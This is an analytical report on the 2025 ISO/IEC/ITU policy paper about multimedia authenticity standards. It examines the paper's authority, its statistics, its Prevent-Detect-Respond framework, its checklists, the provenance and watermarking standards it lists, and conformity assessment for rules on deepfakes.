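# The 2025 policy paper on multimedia authenticity standards and its advice to governments

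## What the paper is, what authority it has and who took it up

In July 2025 three standards bodies published *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards*, a policy paper on synthetic media (images, video, audio or text generated or manipulated with AI). The three are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) and ITU (the International Telecommunication Union). Buttle and Parokkil (2025) advise governments to base their rules for such media on international standards, and to use testing, inspection, certification or audits to check that companies comply. They argue that deceptive media easily crosses borders while enforcement mostly stops at them, and that countries leave gaps between their systems when each invents its own technical requirements. International standards would give regulators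 a shared vocabulary and shared tests. The paper is for policymakers and regulators, including those with little technical knowledge.

### The collaboration and the authors

The paper is from the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS), a forum that IEC, ISO and ITU lead through their partnership, the World Standards Cooperation. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, held a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking on 31 May 2024, during its AI for Good Global Summit. The decision to set up AMAS was a key outcome of the workshop, according to the forum's home page, ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*.

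AMAS divides its work into three pillars. The technical pillar maps existing standards and looks for missing ones. It is led by Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne who also convenes the JPEG image-standards group. The communications pillar, led by IEC, tells governments, industry and the public about that work. The policy pillar gives governments a place to discuss how their rules and the standards fit together. Its leader is Cindy Parokkil, who runs ISO's Standards and Public Policy Programme. Her co-author on the paper is Carol Buttle. ITU's programme for the launch workshop listed Buttle as an international adviser to governments on technology and critical national infrastructure.

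The forum's chair, Alessandra Sala, works for the stock-image company Shutterstock. *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity* (Sala, 2025) lists Adobe, Microsoft and Shutterstock among the members, along with the Internet Engineering Task Force, Germany's Fraunhofer research institute, the Chinese think tank CAICT, the authentication firms DataTrails and Deep Media, and Witness, the only human rights organisation on the list. Another member is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a format for recording where media came from and has Adobe and Microsoft on its steering committee. Several members therefore have a commercial or institutional stake in which standards governments choose.

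AMAS launched the policy paper at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 11 July 2025, with a companion technical paper that surveys the standards.

### One photograph, three kinds of marking

Someone could use an AI tool to edit a press photograph of a flooded street so that the water reaches the shop signs, then post the result.

A label is a notice that people can see or hear without software, such as the words "altered with AI" under a picture. The label can be lost when someone crops or reposts the picture.

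A watermark is a pattern in a picture's pixels that software can detect but viewers normally cannot see. Buttle and Parokkil distinguish two designs. A robust watermark survives compression and resizing, so it can still identify the flood picture after several reposts. A fragile watermark breaks when someone edits the file, so a broken one is evidence of tampering.

A provenance record shows which camera took a picture, when, and which tools later edited it. C2PA's format for such records is called Content Credentials. The software that writes the record signs it with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes the signed material afterwards, the check fails. The record is usually attached to the file as metadata, so it can be lost. Buttle and Parokkil therefore describe "Durable Content Credentials", which add a watermark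 to the picture and match its digital fingerprint so that software can find a lost record.

These methods concern where the picture came from and how it changed, and none of them can establish that what it shows is true. In the paper's terms, a resident who shares the altered picture in good faith is spreading misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm. The person who altered it to cause panic is spreading disinformation. Malinformation is factual material used out of context to do harm, such as a genuine flood photograph from another year posted to discredit a mayor. An "altered with AI" label would not help with the genuine photograph, although a provenance record with a date might.

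Cameras, editing programs and websites can exchange provenance records only if they all write and read them in the same way. An international standard is a technical document, agreed through a recognised international body, that can specify how to do this. Following it is voluntary unless a legislature or regulator makes it a requirement.

### What authority the paper has

The paper is expert advice. AMAS's policy pillar produced it under ISO's leadership with contributions from AMAS members, and the two authors take responsibility for any remaining errors. In the disclaimer at the front, the secretariats (permanent staffs) of IEC, ISO and ITU describe the paper as their collaborative work, but add that its views belong solely to the authors and do not necessarily represent the official positions or consensus of the three bodies' members. The paper "has not been subject to the formal approval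 processes" of the organisations, and it is not an official standard or endorsed by their members.

An ISO or IEC standard gets its authority from the procedure behind it, in which national standards bodies comment on drafts and vote. The policy paper did not go through that procedure. An official can accurately cite it as advice published by the three bodies under the World Standards Cooperation's name, but not as the position of ISO, as United Nations policy or as an international standard. Being listed in the paper's tables also doesn't change a standard's status, which depends on its own approval process, and some of the listed standards are still drafts.

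The disclaimer calls the document a "technical overview and mapping of the standardization landscape", which is a fair description of the companion paper but doesn't fit this one, since it is full of recommendations to governments. The companion paper has the same wording, as readers can check in the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*. The secretariats seem to have used one disclaimer for both papers, but its limits on authority still apply.

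Another reason for caution is that the organisations recommending that governments use standards are in the business of writing them. The advice may well be right, but their endorsement adds little to the arguments. The paper's Creative Commons licence allows a ministry to copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if it gives credit and does not suggest that the three bodies endorse the result.

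### The opening statistics

Buttle and Parokkil open with figures meant to show how urgent the problem is. Several need correction or a better source before anyone repeats them in a ministerial briefing.

The most prominent is the paper's claim, credited to the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the Davos meetings, that misinformation and disinformation rank as the top global risk for the second year running. The next page reproduces a chart from the same Forum report in which they come fourth, behind armed conflict between or within states, extreme weather and geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like).

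Both rankings are real, but they come from different questions. The chart matches the part of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) in which respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a material crisis in 2025. Armed conflict came first, with 23% of answers. For severity over the next two years, misinformation and disinformation ranked first, extreme weather second and armed conflict third, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*. Environmental risks dominate the ten-year ranking. It is therefore accurate to say that misinformation and disinformation ranked first over two years. Buttle and Parokkil get this right a few pages later, where they quote the Forum's phrase "top short-term risks".

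Even when quoted accurately, the ranking measures opinion. The Forum asked more than 900 experts, policymakers and industry leaders what worried them. Their answers strongly suggest that the subject is on the agenda, but they are weak evidence of how much damage synthetic media does. The survey category also covers all false information, including text that people wrote without AI.

The fraud figures are less reliable. According to the paper, 53% of finance professionals had been the target of deepfake scams, "with 43 % falling victim". The source is a survey by Medius, which sells invoice and payment software and so has an interest in the fear of payment fraud. It is also unclear whether the 43% is a share of everyone surveyed, in which case about four in five of those targeted fell victim, or a share of only those targeted, in which case about 23% of all respondents did. The Japanese translators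 chose the second reading and wrote "of these, 43%". An official who wants to use the figure would need to check the original survey.

A chart of "key statistics" on fake news comes from a web page by SDLC Corp, a software company, about how blockchain can verify media. It puts percentages and billions of dollars on a single axis, so the bars can't be compared. Buttle and Parokkil also quote the US Department of Homeland Security on the threat from deepfakes, but their footnote cites a trade article about Wyoming lawmakers.

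The paper also mentions a finance employee whom fraudsters tricked with a deepfake video into transferring "$39 million". The footnote cites a February 2024 Guardian report about a company in Hong Kong. The paper does not specify which dollar it means, but the figure is very probably in Australian dollars. Press reports at the time put the loss at HK$200 million, which was roughly US$26 million or about A$39 million. Reading the figure as US dollars overstates the loss by half.

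The project has used unreliable figures from the beginning. In its report on the founding workshop, ITU (2024) repeated a forecast, credited to "experts", that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2025. The paper's advice rests on arguments about borders and shared technical rules, not on the figures in its opening pages, but those figures suggest that nobody checked the pages very carefully.

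### Attention and adoption

A government would have adopted the policy paper if it had cited it in a law or guideline, structured a rule around its framework, or set up a certification scheme on its recommendation. Attention to the paper is not enough to show that it had influence.

Most of the press coverage followed the press release, which EEJournal (2025) carried. BetaNews' *International collaboration aims to combat deepfakes and AI misuse* repeated the release's line about "recommendations to guide the governance of AI globally" almost word for word. Tech.eu's *Geneva sets standards for trust in the age of AI* (2025) also stayed close to the release, and Digital Forensics Magazine's *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity* (2025) summarized both papers. Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat* added comments from the World Economic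 Forum on what disinformation costs businesses.

Reuters reached the widest audience and went furthest beyond the release. In *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes*, Le Poidevin (2025) referred to an ITU "report" but named neither AMAS nor the policy paper. The main recommendation in her story, that social media platforms should authenticate images and videos before sharing them, is not among those Buttle and Parokkil list, so it is unclear how far the story concerns their paper. She quoted Rosenthol, who helps to run AMAS, and Tomaz Levak, founder of the Swiss firm Umanitek, who spoke at the AMAS workshop during the summit. Her only source without a visible tie to the event was Farzaneh Badiei, founder of the research firm Digital Medusa, who warned that a patchwork of standards would make harmful deepfakes more effective. That supports the paper's central argument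 but is not an assessment of its advice. There is little independent criticism in any of this coverage.

Most of the official attention came from the paper's sponsors. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, ITU's report on the 2025 summit, has a separate section on the policy paper that begins by restating its preface. Elsewhere in the report, ITU correctly describes the Forum's ranking as one of short-term risks. Ambrose Ruyooka of Uganda's ICT ministry joined the two authors on the panel at the launch session, but his participation did not commit Uganda to anything.

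The clearest sign of government interest comes from Japan. The Japanese Standards Association issued the policy paper and its technical companion in bilingual editions, with the English and Japanese texts on alternating pages. According to a note on the last page of the policy paper, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry commissioned the work that produced the edition. The ministry thus considered the text useful enough to pay for a translation, and Japanese officials and companies can now work from it in their own language. But the note contains no endorsement of the recommendations and no plan to carry them out.

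Another venue for the paper was the International AI Standards Summit, which ITU's *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* announced for Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. IEC, ISO and ITU convene that series of summits, and Parokkil was programme lead for the Seoul edition. Any mention of the paper there would be its publishers promoting their own work, and would be little evidence that anyone else had taken it up. The same is true of AMAS's later work. ITU's *Building trust in AI-generated media* lists international policy alignment as one of the forum's three priorities for the following year, and in 2026 AMAS published another paper, on national laws.

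## Framing a rule with the paper's framework and checklists

The paper's main tool for drafting a rule is the Prevent-Detect-Respond (PDR) framework, which sorts measures by whether they prevent, detect or respond to the misuse of synthetic media. Buttle and Parokkil borrow the idea from privacy law and cybersecurity. For example, under a privacy law, a company designs its systems to protect personal data, watches for breaches and answers to a regulator when one happens. Buttle and Parokkil write that governments are "increasingly adopting" such frameworks for multimedia authenticity, but they don't name a government that has done so. They add in a footnote that the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards agency, has two further functions, identify and recover. Recovery would be a useful addition here, because people may still believe a fake after a platform removes it.

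### The measures, row by row

Prevention starts with labels, which are meant to make the use of AI transparent. They work when the publisher is honest, but someone who fakes a recording to deceive voters won't label it. Once people are used to labels, they may also take an unlabelled fake for real. Watermarks have the same aim, but a forger can choose a program that doesn't add one.

Provenance tools are meant to make someone accountable for each piece of content. A missing provenance record proves little, because many genuine recordings have none. Records also don't always reach the audience; Japanese broadcasters, for example, cannot send them over the air, according to 小寺 (2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*. The article covers how the purpose of C2PA's records is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that footage is real.

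Risk assessment is meant to make enforcement more efficient by letting a regulator find where abuse is most common and deal with that first. But the table includes no method for scoring risks, and past patterns are a poor guide to a new kind of attack three days before a vote.

The last preventive measure is public education. Its stated benefit is to reduce accidental misuse by teaching people about copyright law and the consequences of infringement. This is odd in a paper about deception, because understanding copyright doesn't help a voter recognise a cloned voice. Copyright also appears in the entries on explainability and platform bans, and parts of the table seem to address a different problem. In a later post, ITU describes media literacy as the ability to understand, question and verify content, which is closer to what a voter needs.

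Under detection, Buttle and Parokkil list technical tools that check whether images, audio, text and video are authentic, but concede that these lead to a "back and forth war" with people trying to evade them. They don't discuss false alarms, which could be a bigger problem for a regulator. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 campaign recordings, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that is right 95% of the time for both real and fake recordings. It would catch 95 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine recordings, so about five in six of the flagged recordings would be real. A detector's result is therefore a reason to investigate, but shouldn't be enough for a penalty.

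The other detection entry is data protection, which limits how detectors may operate but doesn't detect anything. In the table, the proposed method for ensuring compliance is a manual review of a random sample of the processed data. Such a review can reveal errors but can't ensure compliance, and it creates another privacy risk when staff listen to private recordings.

The first response measure is enforcement, through laws that specify which techniques companies should use and what happens if they don't. A law that names techniques can go out of date quickly. Buttle and Parokkil later argue that standards help by separating technical rules from political cycles. A better law would therefore state the required result and leave the technique to a standard. Penalties also do little against an anonymous forger in another country.

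Explainability means giving people enough information about an AI system, including its training data, to check its decisions. This helps someone challenge a detector's verdict, but explaining why software flagged a recording doesn't show that the flag was correct. People also need a way to bring that challenge, so the table includes clear procedures for disputing decisions about content. The table doesn't set a deadline or require an independent reviewer. Without a deadline, a candidate could win an appeal after polling day, when it would be of little use.

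The harshest measure is the platform ban, which regularly removes access to platforms and websites that "frequently host infringing content". A ban also blocks the site's lawful content, and the table does not define "frequently". Buttle and Parokkil list bans under dispute mechanisms, although a ban is not a way to contest a decision, and ITU kept them there when it reprinted the table in its summit report. A ministry that copies the table should move bans to enforcement, where the need for safeguards is easier to see.

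### The initial checklist and the seven steps

The initial checklist is a single page of questions for regulators, with matching questions for technology companies. Regulators have to work out:

- which types of content the rule covers, and which ministries or agencies need to be involved;
- whether the measures are voluntary or mandatory, and what the penalties are;
- whether a regulatory body exists, and how much capacity it has to enforce the rule;
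- which voluntary international standards could support the rule, and how the country's standards, testing and certification institutions could help;
- which tools exist for each stage in the life of the content, whether they rest on standards, and what their benefits and limits are.

These checklist questions are sensible, and a ministry could include the companies' column in a consultation almost unchanged. But none of the questions covers who is liable, what is exempt or how people can appeal.

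Buttle and Parokkil then give seven steps, each with its own document:

1. Complete the initial checklist, giving everyone with a stake in the rule a chance to explain their needs.
2. Draw up a PDR table for the situation at hand. An election and a natural disaster each need their own.
3. Use the MMCA matrix, a colour-coded table of standards, to choose those that give the necessary level of assurance.
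4. Work through the multimedia content authentication checklist, a long list of questions for judging whether a piece of content is genuine.
5. Use the shorter general checklist alongside the long one, or instead of it when time is short.
6. Turn to the watermarking checklist whenever a question about watermarks comes up.
7. Use the guidance on current and emerging techniques alongside any of the other documents.

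Only the first three steps form a sequence, since officials can use the remaining documents at any time. The list also mixes two jobs. The long and short checklists are mostly for investigators or newsrooms deciding whether a particular recording is genuine, while the initial checklist and the matrix are for people designing a rule. The list has no step for writing the rule, consulting on a draft or reviewing the results.

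### An example: AI-made campaign audio

Suppose an election authority wants a rule on AI-made campaign audio in place before the next vote. The paper includes a relevant case from November 2023, when a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, spread on social media. In the recording, a simulated voice called for pro-Palestinian marches to take precedence over Remembrance weekend commemorations.

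The authority could test its draft against four recordings. The first is a speech in a minority language that a party makes by cloning its own candidate's voice, with consent. The second is a fake confession to bribery that an anonymous account posts. The third is a comedian's AI parody of the prime minister, and the fourth is a genuine speech from which an editor has removed wind noise with AI.

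In step one, the authority works through the initial checklist and learns that it must define the content and find partners. It still has to decide whether "campaign audio" includes automated phone calls, podcasts and voice messages as well as radio advertisements. It might need to involve the telecoms regulator for phone calls and the data protection authority for voice cloning. The checklist includes the question of whether to make the rule mandatory but doesn't help answer it. One voluntary model is industry guidelines, such as the set for image, audio and video that the Dutch and Belgian media companies NPO, DPG Media, Mediahuis and Talpa drew up together, described in *Media groups agree on joint guidelines for AI transparency* (van der Ceelen, 2026). Such guidelines can work for established companies that care about their reputations, but they would do nothing about the anonymous bribery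 recording, and a party in a close race has a reason to ignore them. The authority would probably want a mandatory rule for parties and paid advertising.

**The second step is a PDR table.** The paper has no election version, but the authority can adapt its completed table on misinformation and disinformation in social media. In the deepfake row, the paper recommends awareness campaigns, a prepared plan for dealing with fake video or audio clips, and quick rebuttals on official channels, with evidence where possible. This is good practical advice, and the authority could use most of it during a campaign without a new law. The paper also advises people to add disclaimers to any synthetic media they share, even for benign uses. As a legal duty, that would cover the translated speech and the parody, so the authority must decide whether it wants a rule that broad. The table doesn't cover radio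 or phone calls.

One row is an instruction for government organisations to move their websites to the .gov domain, which is reserved for US public bodies. An authority outside the United States needs to correct this row before using it.

In step three, the authority uses the matrix to get a list of candidate standards for provenance, trust and watermarking. It must first decide how much assurance it needs, which depends on what the rule requires of parties and broadcasters.

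**Steps four and five are the checklists for content.** The long checklist has a heading for "Voice" with nothing under it. An investigator can still use the questions about whether a source is who it claims to be, whether the account's history contains warning signs and whether fact-checkers have already looked at the recording. Most checks on time and place depend on seeing weather, street signs or number plates, so they are little use for sound alone.

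The general checklist is more helpful for the rule itself. Its advice that users consider how alterations might affect the content's meaning and context is the closest the paper comes to a threshold for labelling. Removing wind noise from a speech doesn't change its meaning, but adding a sentence or deleting the word "not" does. The checklist also calls for a way to label content as original or altered and to explain the changes, but it includes no suggested wording.

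**Steps six and seven, watermarks and techniques.** The watermarking checklist includes a question on whether a product can handle audio. The guidance on techniques describes detecting deepfakes by checking facial movements, blinking, lighting and whether sound matches picture, none of which helps with an audio-only recording. Digital signatures are more promising because they work on any file. Parties could sign their official recordings so that newsrooms could check whether a clip came from the party. But a missing signature wouldn't prove that the bribery recording was fake.

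After seven steps the authority has a list of risks, some possible standards and a partial method for checking suspicious clips. It still doesn't have a rule. Four decisions remain, and the following answers are only one reasonable set:

| Decision | What the paper supplies | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much editing triggers a label? | A prompt to consider the effect on meaning | Any use of AI to create or change words that a real person appears to speak |
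| What does the label say? | Advice to mark content as altered and explain the changes | A spoken notice at the start: "This recording contains an AI-generated voice" |
| Who is liable? | A question about penalties, but none about who pays them | The party or advertiser that commissioned the recording; a broadcaster only if it ignores a warning |
| What is exempt? | No list of exemptions | Noise removal and other technical edits; parody that a reasonable listener would recognise |

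Each answer has drawbacks. A listener who tunes in late misses a notice at the start, and repeating it takes up expensive advertising time. The wording may also compete with labels that listeners already know. In July 2026, for example, several music industry organisations launched their own labels for AI-generated content, according to Geo News' *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). The exemption for parody is the hardest to draft because an anonymous forger can claim that any fake is a parody.

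### The missing options matrix

The paper lacks the "regulatory options matrix" that Buttle and Parokkil promise in the preface to help officials determine what to regulate, whether to use voluntary or mandatory mechanisms, and how much effort to put in. Sala also advertised the matrix when AMAS launched the paper. The initial checklist has questions about scope and about voluntary or mandatory measures, but it doesn't compare the options. The MMCA matrix grades combinations of standards by assurance rather than showing how much regulatory effort a problem deserves.

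This is a serious gap for the election authority, which will have to compare its options itself. A proper options matrix could have compared the cost, speed and likely effect of a voluntary code for parties, a labelling duty for paid advertising, and a ban on voices cloned without consent.

### Free expression

Buttle and Parokkil list free expression among the priorities that governments need to balance against preventing online harm. They mention UNESCO's human rights-based guidelines for regulating platforms and note that critics of Singapore's law on online falsehoods worry about free speech. But they provide no test for deciding when a restriction goes too far, even though some of their measures are severe. Besides platform bans, the completed social media table includes the instruction "Enforce removal of content using any jurisdiction law or regulation if available". The deepfake row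 covers malicious use but gives no criteria for distinguishing it from satire.

Satire needs that protection more than most content. The paper's annex lists it as a type of misinformation or disinformation, even though it describes satire as having no intention to harm. It also describes satire as difficult to police because "the perpetrators" argue that nobody should take it seriously. An official who followed both the annex and the removal instruction could easily take down the comedian's parody.

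Leaving fakes unregulated also harms free expression. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reports in *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* that deepfakes targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025. A journalist whose voice is cloned to spread lies may lose the audience's trust. Protecting free expression is therefore a reason to adopt careful rules as well as to avoid broad ones.

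The paper has good reason to leave liability and penalties to national authorities, because advice for very different legal systems has to stay general. The United States has strong constitutional protection for speech, while Singapore's government can order corrections and block access to false content. No single list of penalties or exemptions would suit both, and three standards bodies have no mandate to write one.

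It is a weaker defence of having no test at all, because a general one already exists. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have ratified, allows a state to restrict expression only through law, for one of a few listed purposes, and only where the restriction is necessary, which in practice means checking whether a milder measure would do. A spoken notice on the party's translated speech would probably pass. Blocking a whole platform over the bribery recording would very likely fail, since the authority could rebut the recording or seek the removal of that one clip. The initial checklist could have included this test in three lines.

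### The recommendations to policymakers

Buttle and Parokkil make seven recommendations to policymakers and regulators. In brief:

1. Consider the paper's checklists.
2. Take part in setting and aligning standards, especially through multilateral forums.
3. Consider international standards when setting up regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials of new technologies and rules.
4. Adopt a PDR framework based on internationally recognised standards.
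5. Consider rules on data privacy and bias, so that AI-generated content respects users' rights and avoids discrimination.
6. Support and encourage frameworks for checking the compliance of multimedia content, including requirements on AI risks and deepfakes.
7. Consider a testing or certification scheme for multimedia content authentication, based on international standards.

The paper's recommendation on checklists mistakenly refers to section four, which is about provenance technology. The initial checklist and the steps are in section five, and the longer documents are at the back. ITU repeated the mistake in its summit report. The Japanese translators also left it in, though they corrected the number of a standard elsewhere.

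Four of the seven recommendations ask governments only to "consider" something, which a ministry could do by holding a meeting. Certification is among these four, although the paper discusses the value of checking compliance for several pages. Taking part in standards work means committing staff and money, while "support and encourage" could mean anything from providing a budget to giving a speech. Adopting a PDR framework is the one clear decision, but it settles little about the content of a rule. A government that adopted the framework could require a short spoken notice on campaign advertisements or block the platforms that carry them.

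## Choosing standards and checking compliance

A rule on synthetic media needs technical detail, such as the format of a provenance record and how to check it. Buttle and Parokkil advise governments to take this detail from international standards instead of writing it themselves.

### The case for international standards

If every country defined its own format for provenance records, a camera maker would have to build and test a version for each market, and a newsroom would need software for every format. The paper's example of a shared standard is ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, which the United States, Europe and Japan have each adopted under their own label. The comparison is limited because a manufacturer of heart monitors wants a regulator's approval, while someone faking a politician's voice has no interest in it.

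Buttle and Parokkil also write that a growing body of research shows standards helping innovation. Their footnote cites only a publication by ISO itself.

The paper's legal argument rests on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), a World Trade Organization treaty on technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment. Under the treaty, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. If a regulation follows such a standard and has a legitimate aim, the WTO presumes that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to rebut this.

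However, the TBT Agreement covers only goods. It would apply to a rule that cameras must write provenance records, but a duty on social media platforms to display those records, or on broadcasters to play a spoken notice before a campaign advertisement, probably falls under the WTO's separate agreement on services. The treaty may therefore offer little protection for many labelling rules, a limit that Buttle and Parokkil don't mention.

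The policy paper also warns that standards vary in quality, and advises governments to prefer those agreed internationally through an open process. This matters for Content Credentials because C2PA is a coalition steered by eleven companies and media organisations. A trading partner could dispute whether C2PA's specification is an international standard. ISO approval would make that objection much harder to sustain.

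### How Content Credentials work

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials.

1. **Hashing.** The camera runs the picture through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. If one pixel changes, the string comes out completely different.
2. **Writing the record.** The camera writes the provenance details into a record called a manifest. It adds the hash, which ties the record to this picture.
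3. **Signing.** The camera signs the manifest and adds a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. **Verifying.** A newsroom's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.
5. **Recovering a lost record.** If a website strips the manifest, software can look for a watermark that points to a stored copy. It can also calculate a perceptual fingerprint, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and search a database for a match.

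The last step is less exact than the others. A fingerprint that still matches after compression may also match after a small forgery, so a copy edited to show slightly higher water could match the record of the genuine photograph. That match is useful if the software shows the original next to the copy, but if it shows only a tick, the forgery could look authentic.

A valid signature on a photo of a flood doesn't prove that the flood happened. The photographer could have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image of a flooded street. The signature would also still be valid if the signer had entered false information.

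A file's digital signature does not necessarily identify the photographer, since the certificate may belong to a company whose software signed the file. Wagenpfeil (2026) proposes binding provenance data to legally recognised digital identities to make the data stronger evidence in European courts. This could help judges, but making it compulsory would endanger people who film police violence.

Content Credentials are probably most useful when the public mainly wants to know who published something. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (October 2026) describes the British government's trial of them on some of its own communications. For other purposes, CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), which came out of a workshop at Princeton, sensibly advises newsrooms not to treat these tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake".

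### The standards on offer

The companion technical paper describes 34 standards and specifications in five groups. Buttle and Parokkil use three of the groups: provenance, trust and authenticity, and watermarking. They leave out asset identifiers and rights declarations, which they consider less relevant to misinformation.

The companion paper is more useful than the policy paper for choosing a standard because it gives the status of each one and the media it covers. These are the main entries on provenance and the JPEG Trust family, as they stood in mid-2025:

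| Standard or specification | Status | Media |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA's Content Credentials | Published 2025 | Any |
| ISO 22144, Content Credentials | In progress | Any |
| JPEG Trust Part 1, core foundation | Published 2025 | Any, with a focus on images |
| JPEG Trust Part 2, trust profiles | In progress | Any, with a focus on images |
| JPEG Trust Part 3, watermarking | Initiated | Images |
| CAWG Metadata, on ownership and authorship | Published 2025 | Any |
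| Originator Profile | In progress | Web pages |
| PROV, a general model of provenance | Published 2013 | Any |

For an election authority with a rule on campaign audio, this shortens the list considerably, because Originator Profile is for web pages and JPEG Trust is mainly for images. C2PA's specification is the obvious candidate, and the authority could add CAWG's metadata to show which party made the recording.

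**ISO 22144** would turn C2PA's specification into an ISO standard. The draft, titled *Authenticity of Information*, covers the manifest, the signatures and the model for deciding which signers to trust. It entered a fast-track process in which a positive vote would have led straight to publication. Buttle and Parokkil wrote in July 2025 that it could "soon" gain official recognition as a global standard.

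That was too optimistic. A committee draft (CD) normally comes before a draft international standard (DIS), which needs approval from at least 75% of voting members (ISO, 2026). The German standards body's entry for ISO's *Authenticity of information* (2025) has changed from DIS to CD, which suggests that the project went back a stage. There is no sign that ISO has published the standard since. A regulator who wants to require Content Credentials now should cite a numbered version of C2PA's own specification.

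ISO/IEC's **JPEG Trust** is further along. Part 1 lets software attach "trust indicators" to a picture, which users judge against their own trust profiles. A court and a picture editor could therefore apply different criteria to the same file. The 2025 edition has been published, but a second is in preparation, and voting on the draft closed on 30 December 2025. A rule should name the edition it means, or companies won't know whether their duties change when a new one appears.

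### Errors in the lists

The policy paper's tables are less reliable. They list drafts alongside published standards, mostly without marking which are which. ISO 22144 appears as a finished standard under provenance and as a committee draft under trust. One entry under trust has no number and is "as yet unnamed". Another, ISO/IEC TR 24028, is a technical report that gives an overview of trustworthiness in AI, so a company could not really comply with it.

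The watermarking list is the weakest. It includes *A Review of Medical Image Watermarking Requirements for Teleradiology*, an academic article about protecting scans that hospitals send to each other. The table credits it to NIH, the US health research agency, perhaps because NIH runs an online archive of medical papers. The companion paper has the same entry. The list also includes an overview of copyright protection for digital publications, which has little to do with deepfakes.

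JPEG Trust also appears under two numbers. The main tables correctly list it as ISO/IEC 21617, but the guidance on techniques lists it as the "ISO/IEC 19566 series", which is a separate family called JPEG Systems. A ministry that copied the wrong number into a regulation would require the wrong standard. The Japanese translators missed this error too.

Besides containing errors, the lists are out of date. ITU approved *Artificial intelligence generated content* (2025), a general framework, three months after the paper came out. AMAS has also released an updated technical paper, which its chair announced in a post for ITU. Officials should start with that version and check each standard's number in the catalogue of the body responsible for it.

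### The MMCA matrix

The MMCA matrix is meant to help officials use these lists to make a choice. It has a table for each of the three groups, with columns for strong, medium and foundational assurance. The columns contain the same items and differ only in colour, which marks an item as essential or advised.

A black-and-white printout or text-only copy of the matrix therefore can't be used to choose a level. Colour-blind readers may have the same problem with the coloured version. Anyone using the matrix should work from a coloured original and write "essential" or "advised" beside each item before sharing the copy.

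Buttle and Parokkil's claim that assurance rises with the number of items a scheme incorporates is doubtful, because many of the items don't concern authenticity. Only five of the twelve entries in the provenance table are about provenance. The other seven include standards on AI bias, risk management and information security, as well as privacy law and secure coding practices. A company could follow all seven and still sell a tool that loses the provenance record whenever someone crops a picture. Two of the five provenance entries, ISO 22144 and C2PA, also describe the same technology, so adopting both adds very little.

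The watermarking table includes "legal compliance for jurisdiction", which is an odd entry in a table where some items are only advised. The matrix also doesn't define "strong", so an election authority can't tell from it how many forged records a strong system would let through or how often the system would reject a genuine one.

### Checking compliance

Conformity assessment means checking that something meets a standard or rule. For campaign audio, a laboratory could test whether a watermark survives a phone call, and an inspector could check a sample of advertisements for the spoken notice. An auditor could examine how a party stores its signing keys. A certification body could review such evidence and issue a certificate. These checks vary greatly in cost, and a small radio station could reasonably just declare that it complies.

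Buttle and Parokkil refer regulators to the WTO TBT Committee's March 2024 guidelines on choosing appropriate and proportionate procedures. The guidelines are voluntary, allow for different national approaches and new methods, and supplement existing guidance. They repeat the treaty's requirement that governments use relevant international guides, but state that regulators "are not limited in their choice". Their useful idea is proportionality. A vendor whose detector can lead to the removal of political speech, for example, should face stricter checks than the radio station.

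If two countries accept each other's test results, a company only needs to pay for one test. The paper lists this mutual recognition among the benefits of combining standards with conformity assessment, but the countries also need to agree on which laboratories they trust and what counts as a pass.

As a model, the paper offers the EU AI Act's checks on high-risk AI systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to show that it meets requirements in seven areas:

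- risk management;
- data governance;
- technical documentation;
- record keeping;
- transparency and information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Several of these requirements would suit a deepfake detector. Record keeping would help a candidate challenge a wrong result, and human oversight would mean that a person reviews the software's result before a takedown. But the checks apply to a system before its release and don't establish whether a particular recording is genuine. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the model involves less independent scrutiny than the paper's term "independent assurance" suggests.

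The system is also largely untried. Buttle and Parokkil call the Act "proposed", although it had been in force since August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI systems had not yet taken effect, and the EU has now postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A government that wants to copy the system will have little experience to learn from for some time. Buttle and Parokkil ask whether generative AI and content authentication need something similar, but do not answer.

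### C2PA's programme and tests on platforms

The paper recommends considering a certification scheme but does not propose a design for one. Someone still has to decide what to certify, who does the testing, how long a certificate lasts and when to withdraw it.

C2PA has answered some of these questions for its own format. Its conformance programme began in 2025. Companies submit products that write or read Content Credentials, with evidence that the products follow the specification and protect their signing keys. C2PA publicly lists the products it approves, and their makers can then obtain signing certificates from authorities C2PA trusts. Google's Pixel 10 phone reached the higher of the programme's two assurance levels in September 2025.

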